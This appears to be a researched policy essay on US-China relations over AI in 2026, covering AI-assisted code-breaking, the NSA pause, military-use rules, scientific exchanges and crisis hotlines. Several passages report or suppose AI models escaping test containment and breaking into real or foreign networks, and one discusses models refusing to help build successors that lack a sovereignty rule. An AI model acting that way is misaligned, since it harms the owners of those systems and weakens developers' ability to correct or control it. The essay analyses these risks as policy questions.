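Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. Cryptographers test a method by trying to break it, and they come to trust the methods that survive. A newly found weakness helps both defenders, who can switch to a stronger method, and spies, who can read whatever the weak one still protects.

In July 2026, Anthropic published two such findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and to find a new attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding endangered a system in use.

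Outsiders could check the HAWK and AES attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the researchers could send others the code. The AES attack is harder to confirm because it only speeds up a calculation. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts may still have to check that it proves the right statement. Willison (2026) quotes the argument that the attacks came at an ideal time, because the world was already replacing its old encryption and could test the new methods before relying on them.

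By December Anthropic was far more secretive. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

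The request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the United States. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said all three companies had complied. Anthropic had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's research had almost stopped in November.

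On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

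The statement did not announce a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had complied. They may have paused some work and chosen not to say so, or they may disagree with the unnamed sources about what counts as a pause. In either case, nobody had declared a limit that a foreign government could hold the United States to. Beijing learned of the reported pause from leaks and could not tell from the public record if the work resumed.

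### Two ways to read the NSA's role

The NSA's involvement has a reassuring explanation. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the most advanced models and handle an encryption crisis. The NSA also warned the public sooner than the companies had expected and published instructions for replacing weak encryption. An agency that cared only about spying would have had reason to keep quiet, because foreign governments that follow those instructions become harder to spy on.

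A less friendly reader would point to a rule that the NSA is considering. According to Geo News, it would give the agency a first look at any important finding from AI-assisted code-breaking. The agency could then study a weakness before anyone else knew that it existed. It may also require security clearances for sensitive research and limit what commercial customers can do. The pause applies to companies, and the NSA has announced no pause in its own code-breaking. New encryption cannot protect messages that a spy agency recorded years ago and may now be able to read.

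The warning and the proposed first look are compatible, because an agency whose job includes both may sincerely want to keep Americans safe and also want to read everyone else's messages. A rival can therefore treat the warning as real but limited evidence of restraint. It would be more convincing if the NSA also promised to disclose later weaknesses within a fixed time, though a secret agency would have trouble proving that it had kept its promise.

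The pause also binds only Americans. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a study of 119 designs for new Chinese encryption standards, which China had invited the world to test. Researchers in Finland and China found 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, with the help of Chinese AI models. The findings show that Chinese researchers have the tools and the interest to look for flaws in encryption. They do not show that Chinese models can break the encryption people use today, because the designs were experimental. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the American effort would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

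One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back almost two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. By those figures, the company may have given up as much as two-thirds of its lead in this field. But the sacrifice was Anthropic's, not the NSA's. If the NSA carried on with the same research, the pause was not a costly signal from the American state, because the state gave up very little.

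VandeHei adds that the NSA sometimes delays the release of models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The news would strengthen the Chinese belief that American companies' models effectively belong to the state. It also suggests that Washington could enforce a promise to Beijing about what those companies release.

### Companies' rules on military use

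A developer can let its model learn a skill but forbid customers to use that skill for war. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. OpenAI's rules prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. Neither company needed anyone else's permission to change its rules. In 2025, the US defence department announced awards to four American developers, including Google and OpenAI.

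Early in 2026 the department challenged Anthropic's rules. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not overrule lawful military decisions. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. When the company refused to drop them, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence work. *Before parity* calls the designation capricious. Anthropic sued, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

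Anthropic accepted a serious penalty to keep its rule, which is good evidence that the company meant what it said. The dispute is poor evidence of American restraint, however, because the government tried to remove the limit and could turn to another supplier. Such a rule would restrict the armed forces only if every capable developer adopted it or Congress made it law.

Even if the department had accepted both exceptions, China would have gained little protection. One concerned the surveillance of Americans. The other would have required a person to make the final decision to fire, but the armed forces could still have used Claude to spy on China, find flaws in its power grid or plan an attack. Governments' own pledges to keep humans in control of weapons also allow these uses.

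Rules on use are also hard for outsiders to check. Anyone can read a published policy, and a journalist may notice when a company changes it, but a foreign government cannot see what American officers ask a model to do on a classified network. The developer may not be able to see it either. The dispute with Anthropic became public because the two sides disagreed. If they had quietly agreed to drop the exceptions, the Chinese government might never have known.

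### Teaching models to respect sovereignty

Patell and Guest propose protecting foreign states directly, by training models to refuse to help destroy or subjugate them. Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave, and train their models to follow them. They could add to these specifications the principle of respecting other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has promised to uphold in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

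The modest form of the proposal is mainly a signal. Patell and Guest think it would show that the United States still valued sovereignty, even if Americans could easily evade the rule. The signal would be more convincing if laws or internal procedures made the rule hard to remove. A much more ambitious version would be a foreclosure guarantee, under which every American model would refuse reliably and permanently.

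That version would have the same problems of reliability and proof as all such guarantees. The model might also be unable to tell when the rule applied. An engineer who asks for flaws in a common type of router may be protecting an American hospital or preparing to break into a Chinese one, and the request could be identical. If the model refused whenever it was unsure, it would be useless for defence. A spy agency could also divide an operation into small tasks that each looked innocent.

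The two governments also disagree about what sovereignty covers. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons to defend itself. The Shanghai Communiqué handled this disagreement by stating each side's position in careful language, but a model asked to help plan Taiwan's defence would have to either help or refuse. Beijing might conclude that the rule meant nothing if the model helped, and Congress would be unlikely to accept a refusal.

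Patell and Guest also point out that a model that respects sovereignty might help its developer build a successor that does not. To prevent this, the model would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same rule, and each later model would have to do the same. But developers need to be able to change a model's goals to correct dangerous mistakes, and this arrangement would, by design, make that harder. Someone could also use the same technique to make a malicious principle permanent.

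A rule that developers can change may therefore be safer, provided rivals hear about the change. Congress could require public notice before any developer removed the sovereignty rule from a model, including military versions. Other states would then see a sudden removal as a warning that American plans might have changed. The hardest part would be applying the law to classified models, which worry rivals most.

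## What can exchanges between laboratories achieve?

Exchanges between laboratories give a foreign government a partial view of the daily work of an AI developer's researchers, which it cannot get from reading the developer's rules. In these exchanges, scientists visit their counterparts abroad, compare methods and sometimes run experiments together.

People who work together for years learn how good the other side is and which problems it finds hard. They settle on common methods, so that each country can interpret the other's test results. They may also notice when a colleague stops writing or a subject no longer comes up in talks. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a laboratory's specialists in software flaws all stopped attending conferences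 at once, foreign colleagues might suspect that they had moved to secret work. This would be the kind of early sign of a changed plan that Brundage asks for.

### American and Russian weapons scientists

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists ran a joint experiment on measuring nuclear explosions. Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, thought its real benefit was the chance to talk to American physicists, according to *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016). The Soviet side then proposed an exchange of visits. Siegfried Hecker, the director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, struggled to get his government's permission, as Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* recounts. The Russian weapons laboratories were in cities that Soviet maps had left out, but in February 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the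 two countries' laboratories toured each other's sites for the first time.

The scientists began with basic physics, such as producing extremely strong magnetic fields. Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart alone produced more than 400 papers. From 1993 Americans and Russians also looked for weak points in the protection of Russia's uranium and plutonium, and installed better equipment. The Russian navy eventually let Americans into the sites where it stored warheads, on condition that they told nobody outside their programme, even in Washington.

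They also worked on warhead safety, since Russia was dismantling large numbers of old weapons and dismantling is the most dangerous stage in a warhead's life. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, written by participants and published by a Stanford University research centre, reports more than 100 joint projects under an agreement that took effect in 1995. In one exchange, the Americans described an industrial solvent that removes explosive stuck to metal parts, and a Russian stood up and called it a gift. The participants believe the work endangered neither country's secrets.

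The disasters that the West feared in Russia's nuclear complex did not happen, and Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, reports no stolen weapons, no serious accidents and very little lost material. The exchanges were not the only reason, because the United States also paid for secure containers, rail cars and a storage site. But each side did become more confident that the other's stockpile was safe. Lindemuth adds that the joint research became the main part of an American effort to ensure Russia complied with the ban on nuclear tests.

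The scientists knew a great deal about how Russia looked after its weapons, so they could be confident that it would not lose them. That knowledge was not a reason to be confident about what Russia's leaders would do with the weapons, and the scientists had no control over those decisions. Hecker himself describes Russia's later nuclear doctrine as much more aggressive.

Governments ended the cooperation. The United States added legal restrictions, Russia grew reluctant to admit Americans, and the warhead safety agreement lapsed in 2005. After the conflict in Ukraine began in 2014, the United States stopped cooperating on nuclear energy and Russia stopped cooperating on nuclear security. Hecker thinks each government treated the work the other wanted as a favour it could withhold. The scientists lost contact because of a public quarrel between their governments, so their absence was poor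 evidence of a new secret project.

### What visitors to China saw and missed

The American exchanges with China owed much to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had quiet links to the Chinese weapons programme. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site. Agnew took rock samples from the tunnels home for analysis. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that five more Americans visited in 1990, three of them connected with intelligence work. Pan explains in *Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* that what such visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. A government that opens its laboratories to reassure a rival should therefore expect the rival's spies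 to benefit.

Visitors can also miss a great deal. In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the headquarters of China's weapons laboratories. Their hosts were frank and curious, and said they wanted to conduct a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test at Lop Nur that week, while the head of the weapons programme was entertaining the Americans, and Hecker did not know. According to a later history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, the test was meant to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead. A test in 1996 did demonstrate a safer explosive, so the hosts had told the truth about safety but left out the work on the new warhead.

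The American government approved a formal exchange programme in 1994 but limited it to subjects such as protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The programme's high point was a week-long demonstration of technology for these tasks in Beijing in June 1998. The limits kept the Americans away from most of the work that concerned them. Hu Side, who had hosted Hecker in Mianyang, later told him that only about 100 of the weapons academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks.

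The exchanges collapsed in 1999, when a House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. The American government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, and held him in solitary confinement. It never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained American secrets through espionage, but had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones.

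The panel pointed out that scientific contacts could still be valuable. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a reply to the accusations, says that elaborate controls had governed the exchanges from the start. The exchanges ended anyway when China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. In 2004 China demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", so the weapons scientists never resumed the programme.

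Hecker, who helped to create the exchanges, still thinks it was right to hold them. But he believes that China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted particular secrets. Chinese visitors and students saw how Americans trained scientists and checked computer models against experiments, and China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories in a similar way. He now considers those laboratories competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining weapons without testing. Controls on classified documents could not have prevented this, because the useful knowledge was not classified.

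### Twenty years of practice with earthquakes

In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to create the Group of Scientific Experts, which would work out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Its members, mostly seismologists, came from both sides of the Cold War. They had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and for most of the group's existence there was little prospect of one.

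*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how the group designed a system and tested it. In the first global test, in 1984, stations reported basic measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mostly through the telegraph links of the world's weather services. By 1991 they could also exchange full recordings, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The third test began in 1995 with a single prototype centre in Arlington. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre catalogued 99,212 events before it stopped in 2000. Diplomats had concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the treaty's organisation in Vienna took over the software.

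Earthquakes produce the same kinds of signals as underground explosions, so the experts could practice detecting secret tests without anyone revealing a weapon. The data were also useful to earthquake science.

The group's official status also helped. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), published by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, notes that the group's link to the conference gave governments a reason to pay for stations and send experts. It concludes that technical work can begin before governments have even agreed to negotiate. The group's work did not resolve the political disagreements, however, and the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

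In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers the group an imperfect model for AI because it took two decades and relied on existing arms control institutions. He recommends short cycles of joint testing that experts can revise as the technology changes.

### The unofficial dialogues on AI

American and Chinese AI developers are not known to have exchanges like those between the weapons laboratories. The existing contact is mostly "Track 2" dialogue, in which people without government authority discuss matters that their governments find difficult.

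The longest-running example is a dialogue that began in October 2019 between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. It has met 14 times, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two sides have published research papers and three reports on terminology. Shared terms matter because a promise to keep a weapon under "human control" is worth little if each government means something different by it. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, describes the people suited to Track 2 work as think-tank staff, scholars and retired officers, which leaves out serving officials and the engineers who build frontier models.

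Scientists also meet to discuss AI safety. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, senior computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have drafted joint statements. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, says that Track 2 talks have also covered AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats, and that many experts on both sides share worries. Participants in these meetings exchange ideas and concerns but do not open their laboratories to one another.

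In April 2026, two weeks before the American and Chinese presidents met, three American experts spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) say in *Ahead of Beijing* that they went as researchers, although Kelly had worked at the White House, Beall at the Pentagon and Elmgren at OpenAI. At two public forums they discussed the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI. Elmgren explained how developers can monitor models, and Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early warning signs. They also met privately with Chinese officials and people from industry, but they do not name the companies. They describe a useful conversation but do not report that either side saw the other's unpublished work.

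Experience with nuclear dialogues suggests that such talks would achieve modest results. In a review cited by Hecker, Brad Roberts found that semi-official nuclear dialogues between Americans and Chinese improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and vocabulary, but produced no lasting change in policy and did not greatly reduce mistrust. The dialogues did continue when official contact failed. After Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, he organised workshops with some of the Chinese weapons scientists whom his old laboratory could no longer meet.

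### The accusation of copying

Talks about AI now face an accusation much like the one that ended the nuclear exchanges. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, with the most serious claims against the first three. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

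China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, said that American companies used distillation too, and threatened countermeasures, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the Commerce Ministry had flatly denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while saying that the practice was widespread in both countries.

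The Chinese reply is weak on the main point, because a company can use a common technique on a model without permission. The American claims also deserve some caution. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes, and both compete with the companies they accused. Even evidence of large-scale copying would not by itself show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying.

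Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, so cancelling scientific exchanges would do little to stop it. But the accusation of copying makes those exchanges much harder to defend in Washington. The accused companies are also the ones whose engineers would have to take part for Americans to learn anything about China's best models. In Beijing, the accusation strengthens the suspicion that Americans use security as an excuse to hold back competitors.

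The dispute affects how an exchange should work, since a model's answers can pass on some of its ability. Visiting researchers who could question a rival's model without limit could use the answers to train their own. A joint study of 2,000 questions would be roughly a thousandth of the alleged scale or less, although well-chosen answers might still be useful for training. The host could reduce the risk further by letting visitors see the answers but take away only the scores.

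### Which subjects can rivals share?

Some of the safety research that laboratories could share also makes a technology more useful for war. During Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, his hosts asked for help with electronic locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. American officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it, and Agnew thought them short-sighted. Better locks would have made an accidental or rogue explosion less likely, which benefits everyone, but they might also have made Chinese leaders more willing to keep weapons ready to fire.

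AI safety research varies in the same way. Methods for making models obey would also help an army, and even a test of hacking skill can pass on capability. If a computer can mark the test automatically, a developer can use it for training, by rewarding the model each time it breaks in. A rough ranking, from the safest subjects to the riskiest, might look like this:

| Subject | What both sides gain | What capability it might pass on |
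|---|---|---|
| Terminology and reports of accidents | Less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | Very little, if reports leave out how an attack worked |
| Keeping models contained during tests | Fewer escapes into foreign networks | Little |
| Protecting models from theft | Fewer powerful models in criminal hands | Little, though the rival becomes harder to spy on |
| Tests of dangerous skills | Results that both sides can compare | Training material, if the tasks themselves change hands |
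| Methods for making models obey | Fewer accidents | More dependable weapons |

The subjects that are safest to discuss reveal the least about a state's intent. A hostile state would gladly discuss terminology or precautions for tests, because it wants to avoid accidents too. Such talks can help the two sides get to know each other, but in Kydd's terms their stakes are very small. To learn about intent, a rival would need people inside the other side's laboratories for long periods, able to notice when staff or computers moved to other work, and even the nuclear laboratories rarely allowed that.

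Hecker observes that a secret soon goes out of date, while knowledge of how to do research lasts. In AI, a secret may lose its value within months, which makes an occasional leak easier to tolerate. But the American lead is also only a few months, so a single leaked technique could erase much of it. China has less to learn from American research methods than it did in the 1980s, because its AI laboratories are already strong.

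Exchanges might avoid much of this difficulty if they focused on equipment for monitoring large AI computing centres, as Daley suggests. Laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and security agencies would test what the equipment detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They could begin with separate national trials or unofficial ones. The trials would not need a frontier model, because small models on older chips could stand in for secret projects, much as earthquakes stood in for bombs.

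## What have governments agreed so far?

The official agreements on AI between the United States and China resemble the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which made an accidental war less likely without limiting any weapons. The best known were hotlines, advance notice of military exercises and rules for encounters between warships.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced his final decision over the radio to save time. The next year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In June 1967, during Israel's war with its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean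 could watch where the aircraft went, so Soviet leaders could check his claim.

An army gathering for an exercise looks much like one gathering for an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states in Europe and North America agreed to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 cut the threshold to 13,000 troops, lengthened the notice to 42 days and let states inspect each other's exercises. A government planning a surprise attack would not want to announce its troop movements six weeks ahead, but if it didn't, its neighbours could treat the unannounced movements as a warning.

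American and Soviet warships often sailed dangerously close to each other, and some collided. A 1972 agreement banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and specified how captains should signal what they were about to do. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

All these measures dealt with how military forces were used. The rival could already see the ships and tanks, and the measures helped it understand what they were doing. A rival can observe much less of what a state does with AI. For example, if a model escapes from a test and breaks into a computer system, the break-in looks much like a deliberate attack.

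### The 2023 workshop

In 2023 OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on adapting these measures to AI. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, set out the participants' proposals. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, was one of the authors. They proposed:

- **Crisis hotlines**, so that governments could ask who or what was responsible for a dangerous act and explain which acts they would not tolerate.
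- **Incident sharing**, in which developers or governments report accidents and near misses, as airlines do.
- **Model, transparency and system cards**, which are documents that describe a model's purpose, limits and test results.
- **Content provenance and watermarks**, which help people recognise AI-generated material, such as a forged video of a president ordering troops to surrender.
- **Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises**, in which people from different organisations look for a system's weaknesses together or rehearse a crisis.
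- **Dataset and evaluation sharing**, so that others can repeat the same tests.

A rival could learn something about what a state's AI can do from the system cards and shared evaluations. Hotlines and incident reports concern how the AI is used, and watermarks mainly help governments tell real events from forged ones. None of the proposals directly tests whether a state intends its AI as a weapon.

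The case for hotlines rests partly on an accident that involved no modern AI. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. By the workshop's account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected the error, but the crew acted on the first reading. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he said nothing because he trusted Aegis over his own judgment. An outsider would have struggled to tell whether the machine, the crew or their orders were to blame, and more capable AI would make such cases even harder to judge.

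A hotline also depends on both sides being willing to answer it. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations. One researcher thought that American officers try above all to avoid escalation, while Chinese officers try to avoid blame for a mistake. Another view was that China's military sees measures such as hotlines as a disadvantage.

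The participants discussed incident reports but could not settle which events should count as incidents, why a developer would report one, or how it could report accurately without revealing trade secrets. They suggested treating a newly discovered ability, such as designing a dangerous chemical, separately from large-scale misuse of a model. Outsiders usually cannot check system cards, and a rival might use them to exaggerate or understate what its models can do, so the participants also wanted joint red teaming.

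The workshop's participants advised states to begin with small, voluntary steps. States can drop or change these more easily than a treaty, so they risk less by trying them. The participants also thought that states could share safety research without sharing ways to make models more capable, though hacking tests are an exception.

They left out cyber risks because governments were already discussing rules for cyberspace elsewhere. By 2026 this had become a large gap. Models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and an AI hotline would be an obvious way for governments to discuss such accidents.

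### The nuclear statement of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

The statement covers only one use of AI. It leaves each side free to let AI search for the other's missiles, interpret warnings of an attack or recommend targets. It also reveals little about either side's intentions, since a leader planning a war would be just as unwilling to let a computer start it. Neither side can inspect the other's launch system to check that the promise is being kept. Still, both governments put the same commitment in writing, so either can quote it to the other.

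### The Beijing summit, May 2026

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They signed nothing on AI, as *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) pointed out before the next summit.

Opinions differed on how much the Beijing meeting had achieved. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited it with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uncertain promise in the new channels. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* was less positive, noting that a new Board of Trade would deal with "non-sensitive goods", which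 apparently left AI, advanced chips and military technology out of the bargaining.

The presidents also adopted a slogan, a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", but their governments interpret it differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". A Chinese list of results from the September summit put "respect" first, a word Chinese diplomats often use when they want other countries to stay out of matters such as Taiwan.

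An agreement to talk shows nothing about what either side's AI can do or how it is used. It is also weak evidence of intent, because a hostile government could find the talks useful for learning about its rival.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China began talks on AI in September, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called them the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier.

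Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, Xi said in the White House talks that the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Trump agreed that they should keep talking, but The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he resisted new curbs.

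The American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese account is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, presents both accounts.

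| Point | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The only substantive difference between the two versions is the name. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list does not mention this. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. A channel for such systems alone would not cover accidents involving today's AI, so the two governments would do well to state that they mean the same thing.

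The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from growing. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

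Most of the channel's details are still missing. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. The published terms also do not name the officials who will staff the channel, set a deadline for replies, or specify what the recipient should do with a warning.

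Two governments can use a channel to warn each other of an AI accident only if they know about it, and they will often depend on AI companies to tell them. The companies will often be the first to learn of an accident, but they may learn of it late, as Anthropic did with the break-in that its first search missed.

### What a warning could prove

A warning sent through the incident channel could give a rival good evidence about how a state is using its AI, depending on when it arrives. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network. If Washington reports this before the hospital notices, it gives up access that a spy would want to keep. A warning that comes only after Chinese investigators have traced the intrusion is weaker evidence, because the access has already been exposed and an attacker would also claim that the model had escaped from a test.

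The earlier method of revising probabilities shows the difference. Suppose again that a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is hostile. If 80% of peaceful states but only 10% of hostile ones would send the early warning, receiving one lowers that estimate to about 5%. If 95% of peaceful states and 90% of hostile ones would call after being discovered, the call lowers it only to about 29%. These figures are invented, and a clever attacker might report one unimportant break-in to win trust for later. Still, requiring each side to report an accident within hours of learning about it would be far more useful than a telephone number.

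For this to work, both sides have to believe that a confession will not be used mainly to embarrass them. Otherwise even a peaceful government would keep quiet and hope nobody found out. The American and Soviet navies partly solved this by holding yearly meetings where officers could discuss a collision as a professional problem. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly proposes that American and Chinese officials get into the habit of talking before they need to.

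### Bessent's plan for testing

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He also expected the dialogue to cover how to keep human judgement in command. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

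This was an expectation rather than a signed commitment, and it covered testing methods but not results. Meeting it would therefore reveal a little about the testers' competence but almost nothing about a model's capability, its use or the government's intent.

The exchange could still lead to sharing scores later, because each country could interpret the other's scores more easily if it knew how the other tests. The two countries could safely start with how to keep models contained during tests, since both want fewer escapes.

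### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, talking for an hour at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the airport and warm words from both leaders, but also fresh friction over American limits on AI chips. The two still disagreed publicly about AI. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Benton, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

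The next day Bessent announced a more specific result on American television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview, in which Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

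These would restrict armed forces very differently. The first might cover a ship's automatic defence against missiles, or a drone that chooses its own target. Under the third, a general could order an offensive and then leave every later decision to machines. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a hundred of them in a minute. Bessent did not say whether a large cyberattack would count as a major operation.

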